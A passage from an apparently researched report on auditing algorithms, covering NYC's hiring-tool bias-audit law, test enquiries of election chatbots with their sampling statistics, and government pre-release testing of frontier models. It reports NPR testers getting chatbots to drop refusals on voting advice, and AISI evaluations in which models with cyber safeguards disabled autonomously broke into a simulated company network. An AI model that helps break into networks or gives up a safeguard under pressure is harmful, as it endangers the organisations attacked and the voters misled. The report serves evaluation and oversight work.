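The published audits looked very good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.80. Most hiring software may be that even-handed, or the auditors may have measured badly. But the researchers also had evidence that employers were withholding bad results. In interviews for a companion study, people in the audit business said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fall below 0.80. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Another employer had taken down a report with ratios below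 0.80 for two groups before the students began, and did not respond when the researchers asked about it.

Withholding a bad audit can make financial sense. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.60 would be useful evidence for the plaintiff. The published ratios are therefore a poor guide to the software that employers in New York use.

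The study also has limits. The employers it covers mostly recruit graduates for professional jobs, and it dates from the law's first months, so the city could not have used it to learn how many employers were breaking the law later on. The department was responsible for finding that out and had more power to do so.

### The Comptroller repeats the city's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, reported on the department's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the auditors interviewed officials, read the department's procedures, tested the complaint system by using it, and repeated one of the department's own reviews.

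In that review of 32 companies with published bias audits, the department found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. Auditors call this kind of repeat check reperformance of a control, and it tests the original reviewer more than the companies. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had a written enforcement workbook and could call on the city's technology office for expertise, but used neither in reaching its conclusions.

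The figure of 17 is a count of possible violations, and one company may account for several, so it does not mean that more than half of the 32 companies broke the law. The companies came from lists, compiled at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, of companies that had posted an audit. All of them had at least tried to comply, so they were not a cross-section of employers. The Comptroller's result raises doubts about the posted audits but does not show how many employers should have posted one and did not.

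The department relied mainly on complaints to find those employers. It received two complaints in two years, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The auditors called 311, the city's general information line, twelve times with complaints about hiring software, and nine of the calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer it was about.

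Bad routing can explain only part of why the city received so few complaints. If it lost three out of every four, the two it received would imply that people made about eight, which is still tiny for a city with millions of workers. The larger obstacle is probably that applicants don't know enough to complain. The department asks them for the name and type of the tool, which they are unlikely to know unless the employer has told them about it. An employer that hides its software completely is therefore the least likely to attract a complaint.

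Sources disagree about whether the city has to wait for complaints. *Null Compliance* says the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that the law permits proactive enforcement but that the department rarely used it. The Comptroller's reading seems right at least for public material, since officials can check a company's website without a complaint, as the department did in its own review of 32 companies. It is less clear how far the department could demand internal records from an employer nobody has complained about.

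### The city's reply

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, training for its staff, and a system that tracks each complaint from start to finish. It also agreed to consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of the software where useful.

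The department disputed the broader criticism, saying that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources justified relying mainly on complaints. Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the possible violations the auditors had identified. The first part of its defence is weak, because the department had looked for violations mainly through a complaint channel that did not work and refused to look in the other places the Comptroller had suggested. The point about resources is harder to dismiss, because checking whether the law covers a tool requires learning how each employer makes its decisions.

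By November 2026 the department had a bigger budget, more staff, a research and analytics division, and a new commissioner who had previously headed consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm advised companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools before the department contacts them. In a speech that autumn, the commissioner set out a strategy for AI that stresses enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. The New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

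None of this is a change in how the city enforces Local Law 144. In August 2026, Cunningham and Witt (2026) still told employers in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that enforcement could tighten quickly if the department carried out the recommendations.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Better complaint handling would also not change the relationship between employer and auditor. A New York auditor who reports low impact ratios creates trouble for the client, who can hire a different auditor the next year. The rule on financial interests does not address this, because it covers stakes in the employer or vendor, not the prospect of another fee.

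The best evidence on whether such an incentive matters comes from audits of factory pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that this system was "largely corrupted". Auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, while the true levels were typically higher.

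The economists then tested a different arrangement in a two-year field experiment. A control group of plants stayed in the existing system. For the other plants, the economists assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had their readings rechecked. Auditors could no longer win or keep clients by pleasing them, and there was a real chance that someone would measure the same chimney again. The auditors falsely reported fewer plants as meeting the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution. The drop in pollution is the more impressive result because it indicates that honest reports changed what the plants did.

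The experiment changed who assigned, paid and checked the auditors all at once, so the comparison with the control group can't show which change had the largest effect. A city that copied only the cheapest change might see much less improvement.

New York could adopt random assignment without much difficulty. Employers would pay a fixed fee to the city, which would pick an auditor at random from a list. Rechecking would be easier than in Gujarat in one respect, because an impact ratio is simple arithmetic and a second auditor with the same records should get the same number. But the department lets employers restrict the data to a particular region or period if they explain why, and a second auditor who receives only the restricted data will confirm the ratio without learning what the employer left out. A proper recheck would have to start with the full list of applicants.

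The approach is harder to copy when the thing being measured is vaguer. If two auditors get very different readings of the same emissions, at least one reading is wrong, but two honest auditors can disagree about whether a language model gives safe advice. Outside audits of AI developers are now under discussion, and using the Gujarat design for them would first require tests that a second auditor can repeat.

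The Gujarat findings also suggest an easy way to examine the audits New York already has. Auditors who adjust their figures to please clients tend to report too many results just within a limit. An unusual cluster of published ratios slightly above 0.80 would suggest that auditors had adjusted their figures. A shortage of ratios below 0.80, with no cluster above it, would fit better with employers withholding bad reports. The count of nine ratios below 0.80 is compatible with both explanations.

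### Random inspections in California

A second body of evidence, from workplace safety inspections in California, is relevant to the decision to wait for complaints. The state's inspectors choose some workplaces at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible for a visit but not chosen. Random selection matters because inspectors who respond to complaints go to workplaces that already have problems, so simply comparing inspected workplaces with uninspected ones could make inspections look useless or even harmful.

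Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that inspected firms had 9 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower workers' compensation costs than uninspected firms. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales or the firms' chances of survival. This answers the common objection that inspections harm business, at least for ordinary safety visits.

Part of the result would not transfer to hiring software. Safety inspectors can order an employer to fix an unguarded saw, but under Local Law 144 a New York inspector who finds a ratio of 0.50 can only order the employer to publish it. Researchers can also count injuries afterwards from compensation claims, whereas applicants whom software has unfairly rejected usually never find out. Random inspections in New York would probably lead more employers to commission and post audits, but the California study cannot show whether hiring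 would become fairer.

Random selection would, however, solve the problem that the Cornell researchers could not. Suppose the department drew 200 large employers at random and required each to state, with evidence, which hiring tools it used and how much weight it gave them. If 60 used a covered tool and 15 of those had no audit, the rate of non-compliance would be 25 per cent, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 16 to 37. The city would then know whether non-compliance was widespread, which neither it nor the Comptroller can currently say. The department would need the power to compel answers. WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas, though the firm mainly discusses this in relation to consumer protection.

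### The charge of audit-washing

Critics of weak audit laws sometimes use the term "audit-washing", by analogy with greenwashing, for an audit that makes a system look tested but shows little about whether it treats people fairly. New York's audits are open to this criticism because an employer can post a ratio that pools unlike jobs and ignores age. In the reports that *Null Compliance* analysed, employers had used the 2 per cent rule to leave out a fifth of the ratios, many of them for indigenous groups. An applicant who reads that a tool has had an "independent bias audit" might well assume that somebody approved it, but the law does not provide for any approval.

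Still, an audit can mislead only people who see it. The students clicked through an average of 19 pages looking for an audit report and usually found none, and the reports they did find were too technical for most applicants. So far, the law has failed much more by leaving applicants uninformed than by falsely reassuring them.

Defenders of such laws reply that a government can improve a weak audit requirement once it exists. The Cornell and Data & Society researchers partly agree. They think the law has made some employers measure their results and ask whether they need the software. They want the city to cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the score. They also propose a single public collection of audits in a standard format, a minimum ratio, and figures on the human alternative, since an applicant who avoids the software may face a more biased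 recruiter. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) draw lessons for other cities from the law's gaps in data, demographic categories and metrics. Their firm sells software for these audits and so has an interest in keeping the requirement, but the gaps they list are real.

It makes more sense for the city to settle what the law covers before setting a minimum ratio. If the minimum came first, an employer whose tool scored 0.75 would have even more reason to declare the tool outside the law or withhold the report. The department could do much of the work on coverage itself, because the narrow meaning of "substantially assist" is in its own rule, not in the council's law. The department changed its draft definitions twice after comments from employers, vendors and advocacy groups, once to give the law "greater focus"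 and once to widen it. A minimum ratio or city-assigned auditors would probably need a council vote.

Other governments may decide that the audit requirement isn't worth fixing. Cunningham and Witt explain that Connecticut's new AI law, which applies to hiring tools from October 2027, borrows from New York's but requires no bias audit. Employers must give applicants a more detailed notice, and courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they decide discrimination claims. Employers therefore have some reason to test their software, but they don't have to publish results that a rejected applicant could use in court.

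## Testing chatbots that answer the public

In a test enquiry, an auditor poses as a member of the public, asks a question with a known answer and records the reply. The New York State Comptroller's auditors did this when they phoned the city's information line with complaints about hiring software. Auditors have long used the method on human staff, and it suits chatbots because it requires no access to their software.

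In July 2004 GAO called 1-800-MEDICARE, the help line of the US health insurance programme for older people, 420 times, asking each of six questions 70 times (Government Executive, *Medicare help line needs improvement, GAO finds*, 2004). Operators answered 61 per cent of the calls accurately and 29 per cent inaccurately. The other 10 per cent got no answer, mostly because operators transferred callers to closed offices or accidentally cut them off. When GAO repeated the test in 2006 with five questions and 500 calls, about two-thirds of the answers were accurate and complete, but the rate varied widely between questions.

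The White House (2006) objected that GAO's callers were not real beneficiaries. It added that Medicare's own monitors had checked a random sample of actual calls and put accuracy at 93 per cent. That figure and GAO's may both be right, since GAO's questions may have been harder than the average call and Medicare's monitors may have graded more leniently. Companies whose chatbots do badly in tests now raise similar objections.

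### Seven chatbots and the 2026 midterms

In October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, the consultancy Dewey Square Group put voters' questions to seven AI products for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG). The products were ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Perplexity and Google's Gemini, AI Mode and AI Overviews. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of reporting by the broadcaster NPR, states that 13.9 per cent of answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. In 5.9 per cent, the error could mislead a voter, for instance about a deadline, the date of the vote or a required step.

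Error rates varied more by product than by question. Claude's answers on voting were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. If every product answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7 per cent. In one answer, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. This is worse than giving deadlines that are too early, because a voter who trusts a late deadline may miss the real one and be unable to vote.

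*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) describes a similar test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation. In June 2026, the researchers asked six models 20 questions about each of ten states. Fifteen of the 20 were ordinary questions, such as whether a person can vote by mail, and five were built around a false or misleading claim. The researchers asked every question in English and Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers. Before grading the answers to the ordinary questions, they wrote a full reference answer to each question from official sources. Analysts then sorted the replies into four main groups: accurate and complete, incomplete, outdated, and inaccurate.

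Of the English answers to ordinary questions, 71 per cent were accurate and complete, 16 per cent were incomplete, and 12 per cent were outdated or inaccurate. The report counts only the outdated or inaccurate answers as potentially misleading. But its grading rules define an incomplete answer as one that could lead to a rejected ballot or a missed deadline, so the figure should include those answers and be closer to 29 per cent.

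Results from other tests differ even more. Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, put more than 3,100 questions on news topics to four of them. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90 per cent of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36 per cent contained a factual error. By contrast, *AI and Elections*, by the nonprofit States United, reports factual error rates of 6.9 per cent for Google's AI answers and 8.2 per cent for ChatGPT in autumn 2025, and no errors in a second round of 402 answers in early 2026.

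| Test | Date | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFPG, as reported by Bot Mutiny | October 2026 | Wrong or outdated | 13.9% |
| | | Error that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, English | June 2026 | Wrong or outdated | 12% |
| | | Wrong, outdated or incomplete | 29% |
| Forum AI, as reported by Bloomberg Government | Published May 2026 | Factual error | Nearly 36% |
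| | | Error, bias or poor sources | 90% |
| States United, second round | January and February 2026 | Factual error | 0% |

These rates don't show a trend, because the studies asked different kinds of questions. States United mostly asked basic ones, such as the date of the general election. De la Fuente and colleagues chose states partly because their rules had recently changed, and models are most likely to be out of date on such rules. In Arizona, for example, all but one of the models gave the deadline for resolving a signature problem as five business days after the election, but the law for 2026 allows five calendar days.

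### The dispute over the developer interface

Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that IFPG had run part of its test through an API, which lets programmers send questions to a model from their own software. The public product can add filters, notices and instructions that users don't see. States United describes a banner on Claude that directs people with election questions to a nonpartisan voter information service. Anthropic said that some of these safeguards may not have been active during the test. IFPG replied that it had checked Claude's answers through the API against those on the web and found them comparable.

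The strength of that reply depends on how many answers the testers compared. If the safeguards cut Claude's error rate from 33 to 23 per cent, testers would need about 300 answers from each channel to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With 30 from each, they could easily conclude that the two channels were comparable. Anthropic's objection is also incomplete, since it establishes only that the answers might differ. The company could put the same questions to its public product and publish the results.

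Testers use APIs because collecting thousands of answers by hand is slow. De la Fuente and colleagues typed their questions into Meta's chatbot by hand but used an API for the other five models, including Claude, so their result for Claude (64 per cent accurate and complete in English) can't settle the dispute either. As a sensible compromise, testers could collect most answers through the API and repeat a random subset in the public product on the same day. They would also have to decide beforehand whether to grade only the text or the whole screen, including any banner.

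### The 3/n rule

An auditor cannot ask a chatbot every possible question, so the conclusion depends on a sample, unlike the Dutch inspectorate's test of the reoffending formula, which covered every combination of inputs. Even if the chatbot answers every sampled question correctly, it may still fail on others.

Suppose a chatbot fails on a share p of all questions. It answers one randomly chosen question correctly with probability 1 − p, and n independent ones with probability (1 − p)^n. The auditor looks for the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance:

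(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence. The same rule gives the earlier figure of 1.5 per cent for 200 housing awards without an error.

After 3,000 clean tests, the limit is one failure per 1,000 questions. If people ask the chatbot a million questions a day, it could still fail 1,000 times a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the auditor cannot tell from these tests. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the auditor would need three million clean tests. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that failures almost impossible to observe in testing will occur once the public uses a model at scale.

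A test that finds no failures is also a poor basis for comparing two models. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes running each model 2,000 times and typically seeing no failures, which puts an upper limit of 0.15 per cent on the failure rate. The researchers could not tell from this whether extra training on secure examples had made failures rarer. Their alternative is to alter the model so that it fails more often, measure the altered model's failure rate and use that to estimate the original rate. Auditors who can only type questions into a public chatbot can't use this method, because they can't alter the model.

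An auditor can ask more questions where failures are likely. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested small models on school mathematics problems, found that failures follow systematic patterns, and used those patterns to direct the sampling. For a chatbot that answers voting questions, an auditor might ask 200 questions about recently changed rules and 200 about everything else. Suppose the chatbot fails on 30 per cent of the first set and 2 per cent of the second, and only 5 per cent of the public's questions concern changed rules. The overall failure rate is then 0.05 × 30 + 0.95 × 2, or 3.4 per cent. Pooling the 400 answers without weighting them would wrongly give 16 per cent.

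### Why reworded questions are not independent

In the 3/n rule, n is the number of independent tests. For the midterms, Anthropic used just over 200 prompts with three variations each, more than 600 in all, to check whether Claude searched the web when someone asked about an election. Suppose an auditor used a similar set to test accuracy. If a model has the wrong deadline for Arizona, it will probably give that deadline however the auditor phrases the question. Three correct answers about Arizona are therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than one correct answer about each of three states.

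Survey statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size:

effective n = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of versions of each question, and ρ is the correlation between their results. If ρ is 0, the versions are independent, and 600 answers without a failure put an upper limit of 0.5 per cent on the failure rate. If ρ is 1, the extra versions add no information, so the effective sample is 200 and the limit is 1.5 per cent. If ρ is 0.5, the limit is 1 per cent. An auditor cannot estimate ρ from a test with no failures, so a cautious auditor assumes it is 1 and counts only distinct questions.

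In the second round at States United, for example, the researchers found no errors in 402 answers. If the answers are treated as independent, the upper limit on the error rate is about 0.75 per cent. But the researchers put a short list of questions to two products about three states, which makes only about 30 distinct questions, each asked a dozen or so times. Under the cautious assumption that repeating a question adds no new information, the limit is about 10 per cent. At least 79 of the answers were also just lists of links, which contained almost nothing that could be wrong.

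Rewording questions is still useful because it can change models' answers. Utah asks voters to write four digits of an identification number on a mail ballot, but in 2026 officials can accept a ballot without them by checking the signature. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about the digits directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the digits, and only four of those explained the signature check. An auditor who asked only the direct question would have concluded that the models handled this rule well.

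### Do the test questions match real use?

Even a test with a thousand independent questions can fail to represent what the public asks. De la Fuente and colleagues consulted election officials about what voters ask, but sent each question without any earlier conversation. Real users add details about themselves and ask follow-up questions. They also use languages other than English. The share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71 per cent in English to 55 per cent in Spanish, so an English-only test would have overstated how well the models serve Spanish speakers.

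NPR's journalists tested longer conversations by posing as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter in New York and asking five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. When the journalists said they were in a hurry and asked again, four gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative. OpenAI replied that the experiment was designed to elicit a particular response and did not reflect how most voters use ChatGPT. That is a fair objection to using the test to estimate how often this happens, but a chatbot that drops its refusal after two or three ordinary messages has a fault even if few people discover it.

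The choice of test users can affect the result as much as the choice of questions. Before the October 2025 election, the Dutch data protection authority compared voting advice from four chatbots with two established online voting aids. The chatbots put one of the same two parties first in more than 56 per cent of cases (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *AP warns*, 2025). Interpreting that figure requires knowing how the test voters' opinions were spread. If half of them were closest to those two parties, the chatbots were only slightly biased.

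### Random variation, updates and hidden instructions

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently each time. De la Fuente and colleagues asked each question once per model and language, and warn that their rankings are only indicative. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89 per cent of 150 English questions and Gemini 3.5 Flash to 84 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Meta's Muse Spark scored 61 per cent, which is too far below GPT-5.5 for chance to explain, though part of the gap may be due to the different way its answers were collected.

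If a model gives the wrong deadline in 30 per cent of its replies to a question, a single run will miss the fault 70 per cent of the time, while ten runs will all miss it only about 3 per cent of the time. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports a test based on this principle, which used 90 prompts and collected 9,000 answers per model, or about 100 per prompt. Repeats measure how reliable the model is on those 90 prompts. An auditor who wants the average error rate across all voters' questions, and can collect 9,000 answers, will learn more by asking 9,000 different questions once each.

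The product may also change during the test. On about 2 February 2026, midway through the second round at States United, Google's AI stopped writing summaries for many election questions and returned only links. Answers had averaged 225 words, but many now contained only nine words of text. Summaries returned on some later days and disappeared again. The researchers had planned to compare an anonymous user with an account that had a history of reading sceptical material about elections. They collected all the answers for that account after the change, so they could not separate the effect of the account from the effect of the new format.

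Even publicly announced changes can make earlier test results obsolete. Anchor Change reports that OpenAI announced ChatGPT would use voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works starting in autumn 2026. Anthropic told NPR that it had recently changed Claude's default instructions to improve the chatbot's responses to requests for voting advice. Such instructions come before the user's question and can make two products built on the same model answer differently, but users usually cannot see them.

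Asking a chatbot the same questions repeatedly can reveal changes in its answers. From July 2024, MIT researchers put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost daily (Kulp, 2025, *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*). They found that the models' associations between candidates and certain traits shifted over time, and that the answers were sensitive to steering. The researchers are now also studying how answers differ between users, but consider it too early to draw firm conclusions about bias or accuracy (Hsu, *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*).

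### Errors by human and AI graders

Graders make mistakes too, partly because the right answer changes. In 2025 a court ruled that Pennsylvania could not reject a mail ballot merely because the voter left out the date or got it wrong. A grader using a reference answer from 2024 would accept the outdated rule and mark the current one wrong.

For the ordinary questions, de la Fuente and colleagues used a language model to look for possible errors, and seven analysts then graded the answers by hand. For the questions built around false claims, a language model graded the answers. Analysts checked its grades for 5 per cent of these 600 answers, or about 30, and judged it between 92 and 100 per cent accurate. Even if all 30 grades were correct, the model's true error rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent, by the 3/n rule.

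Such errors do the most damage when failures are rare. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 20 are wrong. An AI grader detects 90 per cent of the wrong answers and mistakenly flags 5 per cent of the good ones. It flags 18 wrong answers and 49 good ones, so the auditor reports an error rate of 6.7 per cent when the true rate is 2 per cent. If people have graded a large enough sample to measure both of the grader's own rates, the auditor can correct for them:

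true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In the example, the corrected error rate is (0.067 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), or 0.02. The correction gives the right total but doesn't identify the 49 good answers, so people still have to read every answer the auditor wants to cite as an error.

### The evidence file

After Forum AI's test, Anthropic asked to see the underlying data, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). An auditor should be able to supply such data immediately. Financial auditors can often return to the original invoice, but a company may have replaced or withdrawn a model by the time anyone disputes an answer. The auditor's own record may then be the only evidence left.

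| What to keep | Details | The objection it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model and product | Exact version, and whether the question went through the API or the public product | "That is not what our users see" |
| Settings | Language, location, web search, account history, randomness setting and any known system instructions | "You had switched something off" |
| Date and time | For every answer, not just for the test as a whole | "We have changed that since" |
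| Full transcript | Every message, refusal, source and notice, with screenshots of public products | "You left out the context" |
| Reference answers | The official source and the date on which the rule applied | "Our answer was right at the time" |
| Grading | The rules, each grader's first mark and any later change | "You chose a harsh standard" |
| Repeat runs | All of them, including those without errors | "You picked the worst answer" |

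Public chatbots do not always show their exact version. When they do not, the auditor can record the date and ask the same few questions at the start and end of every session, which may reveal a change in between.

Detailed records can also help explain errors. De la Fuente and colleagues logged the sources in each answer and whether the model had searched the web. Only a third of the answers without sources were complete, probably because the model had relied on what it learned in training. A developer can act on a finding like this more easily than on an error rate alone.

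### Would Veterans Affairs notice an error?

A test enquiry measures the answers given on the days of the test. *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), by the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), examined whether the department would learn about bad answers in daily use. VA runs a health service for former members of the armed forces. It gives its staff two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, and allows them to use these with patients' health information. Inspectors read policies and internal messages and interviewed leaders, so the review was closer to a test of controls than to a test of the tools' output.

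VA had no way to measure how much its staff used the tools for clinical work, so the inspectors looked at an internal app where staff share prompts. They found 135 prompts and classed 79 as clinical, including 56 for writing notes and 17 for summaries. Staff chose which prompts to upload, so the collection can show what kinds of use exist but not how common they are.

VA was also piloting Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to a patient's visit and drafts the medical note. The department classed the scribe as high-impact, a federal category that requires monitoring, human oversight and testing before deployment. It did not put the chat tools in that category, although staff used them for similar notes. Its AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines. The inspectors rejected the comparison because chat tools write new text rather than find existing pages. They cited a study of AI-written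 clinical documentation in which 1.5 per cent of the output was invented, and 44 per cent of those inventions could have affected diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected.

The leaders had some support for their approach. In a 2025 memorandum on AI, the White House told agencies to remove unnecessary barriers, and one leader described the guidance as pushing risk management "down to the lowest reasonable level". But the memorandum also requires safeguards in proportion to the risk, and a medical note carries much the same risk whichever tool drafts it.

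The inspectors then searched the system in which staff report medical errors and near misses. It receives about 180,000 reports a year, and none mentioned AI. The absence of such reports is evidence about the reporting system but almost no evidence about the tools. The reporting form had no category for AI, staff might file an incident under the harm to the patient, and nothing in a medical record showed that a chat tool had drafted it. Using the 3/n rule to infer that fewer than one report in 60,000 would involve AI is careless, because the rule assumes that people recognise a failure when it happens.

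In January 2026, before finishing the review, the VA Office of Inspector General warned that the health service had no formal process to report, track and respond to such problems. VA then brought its patient safety centre into the oversight of AI and began work on an AI category for error reports. It has agreed to three recommendations, one of them only in principle: to define permitted clinical uses, to consider applying the scribe's safeguards to the chat tools, and to include AI in its patient safety programmes. The target date for all three is April 2027.

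A new category will help only when staff know or suspect that AI played a part. Labelling every note drafted with a chat tool would be more useful. Auditors could then check random samples of labelled and unlabelled notes against what happened during the visit and compare the error rates. The inspectors followed a similar rule when they used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and documents. They disclosed this in the report and checked the output against the originals.

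### What deployment logs add

Logs of real conversations record what people ask, in their own words, and how often, which no test can show. Anthropic, for instance, told NPR that about 0.01 per cent of US Claude conversations in one week of September 2026 included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, a wider analysis, ranks politics and public record 66th of 189 topics. An auditor can use such figures to choose realistic test questions and weight the results.

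Relevant conversations are hard to find when they are so rare. If 0.01 per cent of a million conversations are relevant, a program searching for those 100 would also return about 1,000 irrelevant ones if it wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the others. Logs also don't record what users did next, so auditors can't use them to distinguish a voter who got the wrong deadline and stayed at home from one who got it but then checked the official website.

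Privacy limits how much of these conversations an outsider can see. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and their politics, and removing names is often not enough to protect them. For example, a message from "the only midwife" in a small town still identifies its author. Companies therefore tend to publish totals, which an auditor has to take on trust. Outsiders also had to trust Medicare's figure of 93 per cent, because it came from the programme's own monitors.

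Under a better arrangement, the auditor would set the rule for drawing a random sample of conversations, the company would remove identifying details, and the auditor would read and grade the conversations on the company's premises without taking copies. The auditor could keep the grades and a reference number for each conversation, so that a second auditor could check the grades for as long as the company keeps the logs. Deleting logs quickly protects users but shortens the time in which anyone can check the findings.

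## Government testers and outside auditors examine frontier models before release

To find out whether an AI model could break into a company's network if its safeguards failed, an examiner needs the developer's help, preferably before the model is released. Questioning the public chatbot isn't enough, because the developer's safeguards make it refuse. Two government institutes now do this work on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available. They are the closest thing AI has to a pre-release inspectorate, but unlike prison inspectors, they can examine a model only if its developer agrees.

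### Two institutes that test by agreement

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the government's science department, tests leading models before and after release. The UK government says developers use AISI's findings to strengthen their safeguards. AISI describes its work with OpenAI and Anthropic as voluntary.

Its American counterpart, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. The companies may hand over versions with safeguards reduced or removed. CIO Dive notes that the agreements build on earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic.

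The centre's current remit, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, covers voluntary agreements and unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, but includes no power to demand a model or block its release. In August 2026 the White House added a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced US models, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House did not disclose the document, the metrics or the starting date. Without the criteria, outsiders could not have known what a model had to do to pass.

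A developer can also decline pre-release testing. In September 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI before release, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). A year earlier, the company had said that it gave government researchers access to its systems at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information, and that it had changed its defences because of their findings. AISI might still test Mythos 5.1 later, but too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch.

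### An attack on Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI reported its newest evaluation, which it carried out with OpenAI's cooperation. Three OpenAI models attacked Zero Energy, a simulated company network. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an attack on an earlier simulated network, The Last Ones, which was small and weakly defended. AISI then built harder networks in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency.

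Zero Energy is the hardest test so far. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a network whose designers had considered likely attacks, reviewed the defences and planted no way in. A model therefore had to find a route that its examiners did not know about, without human help.

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. Its *Incident Report* on an earlier test explains that AISI uses such permissive conditions to learn what a model can do, including how it might help a criminal.

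AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its last run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

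Thesis9 also points out that Zero Energy had no security team watching for intruders and that a setup error gave Astra a head start. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start and still failed, the error alone cannot explain Astra's success, though it may have made the attack easier. Since all the runs were against one network, they measure how reliably Astra gets into Zero Energy but give very little idea of how many real companies it could break into.

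The NCSC responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI had reached a similar view of GPT-6 Astra before releasing it on 3 September. Under rules the company set out before the launch, a model reaches the "Critical" level of cyber ability if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

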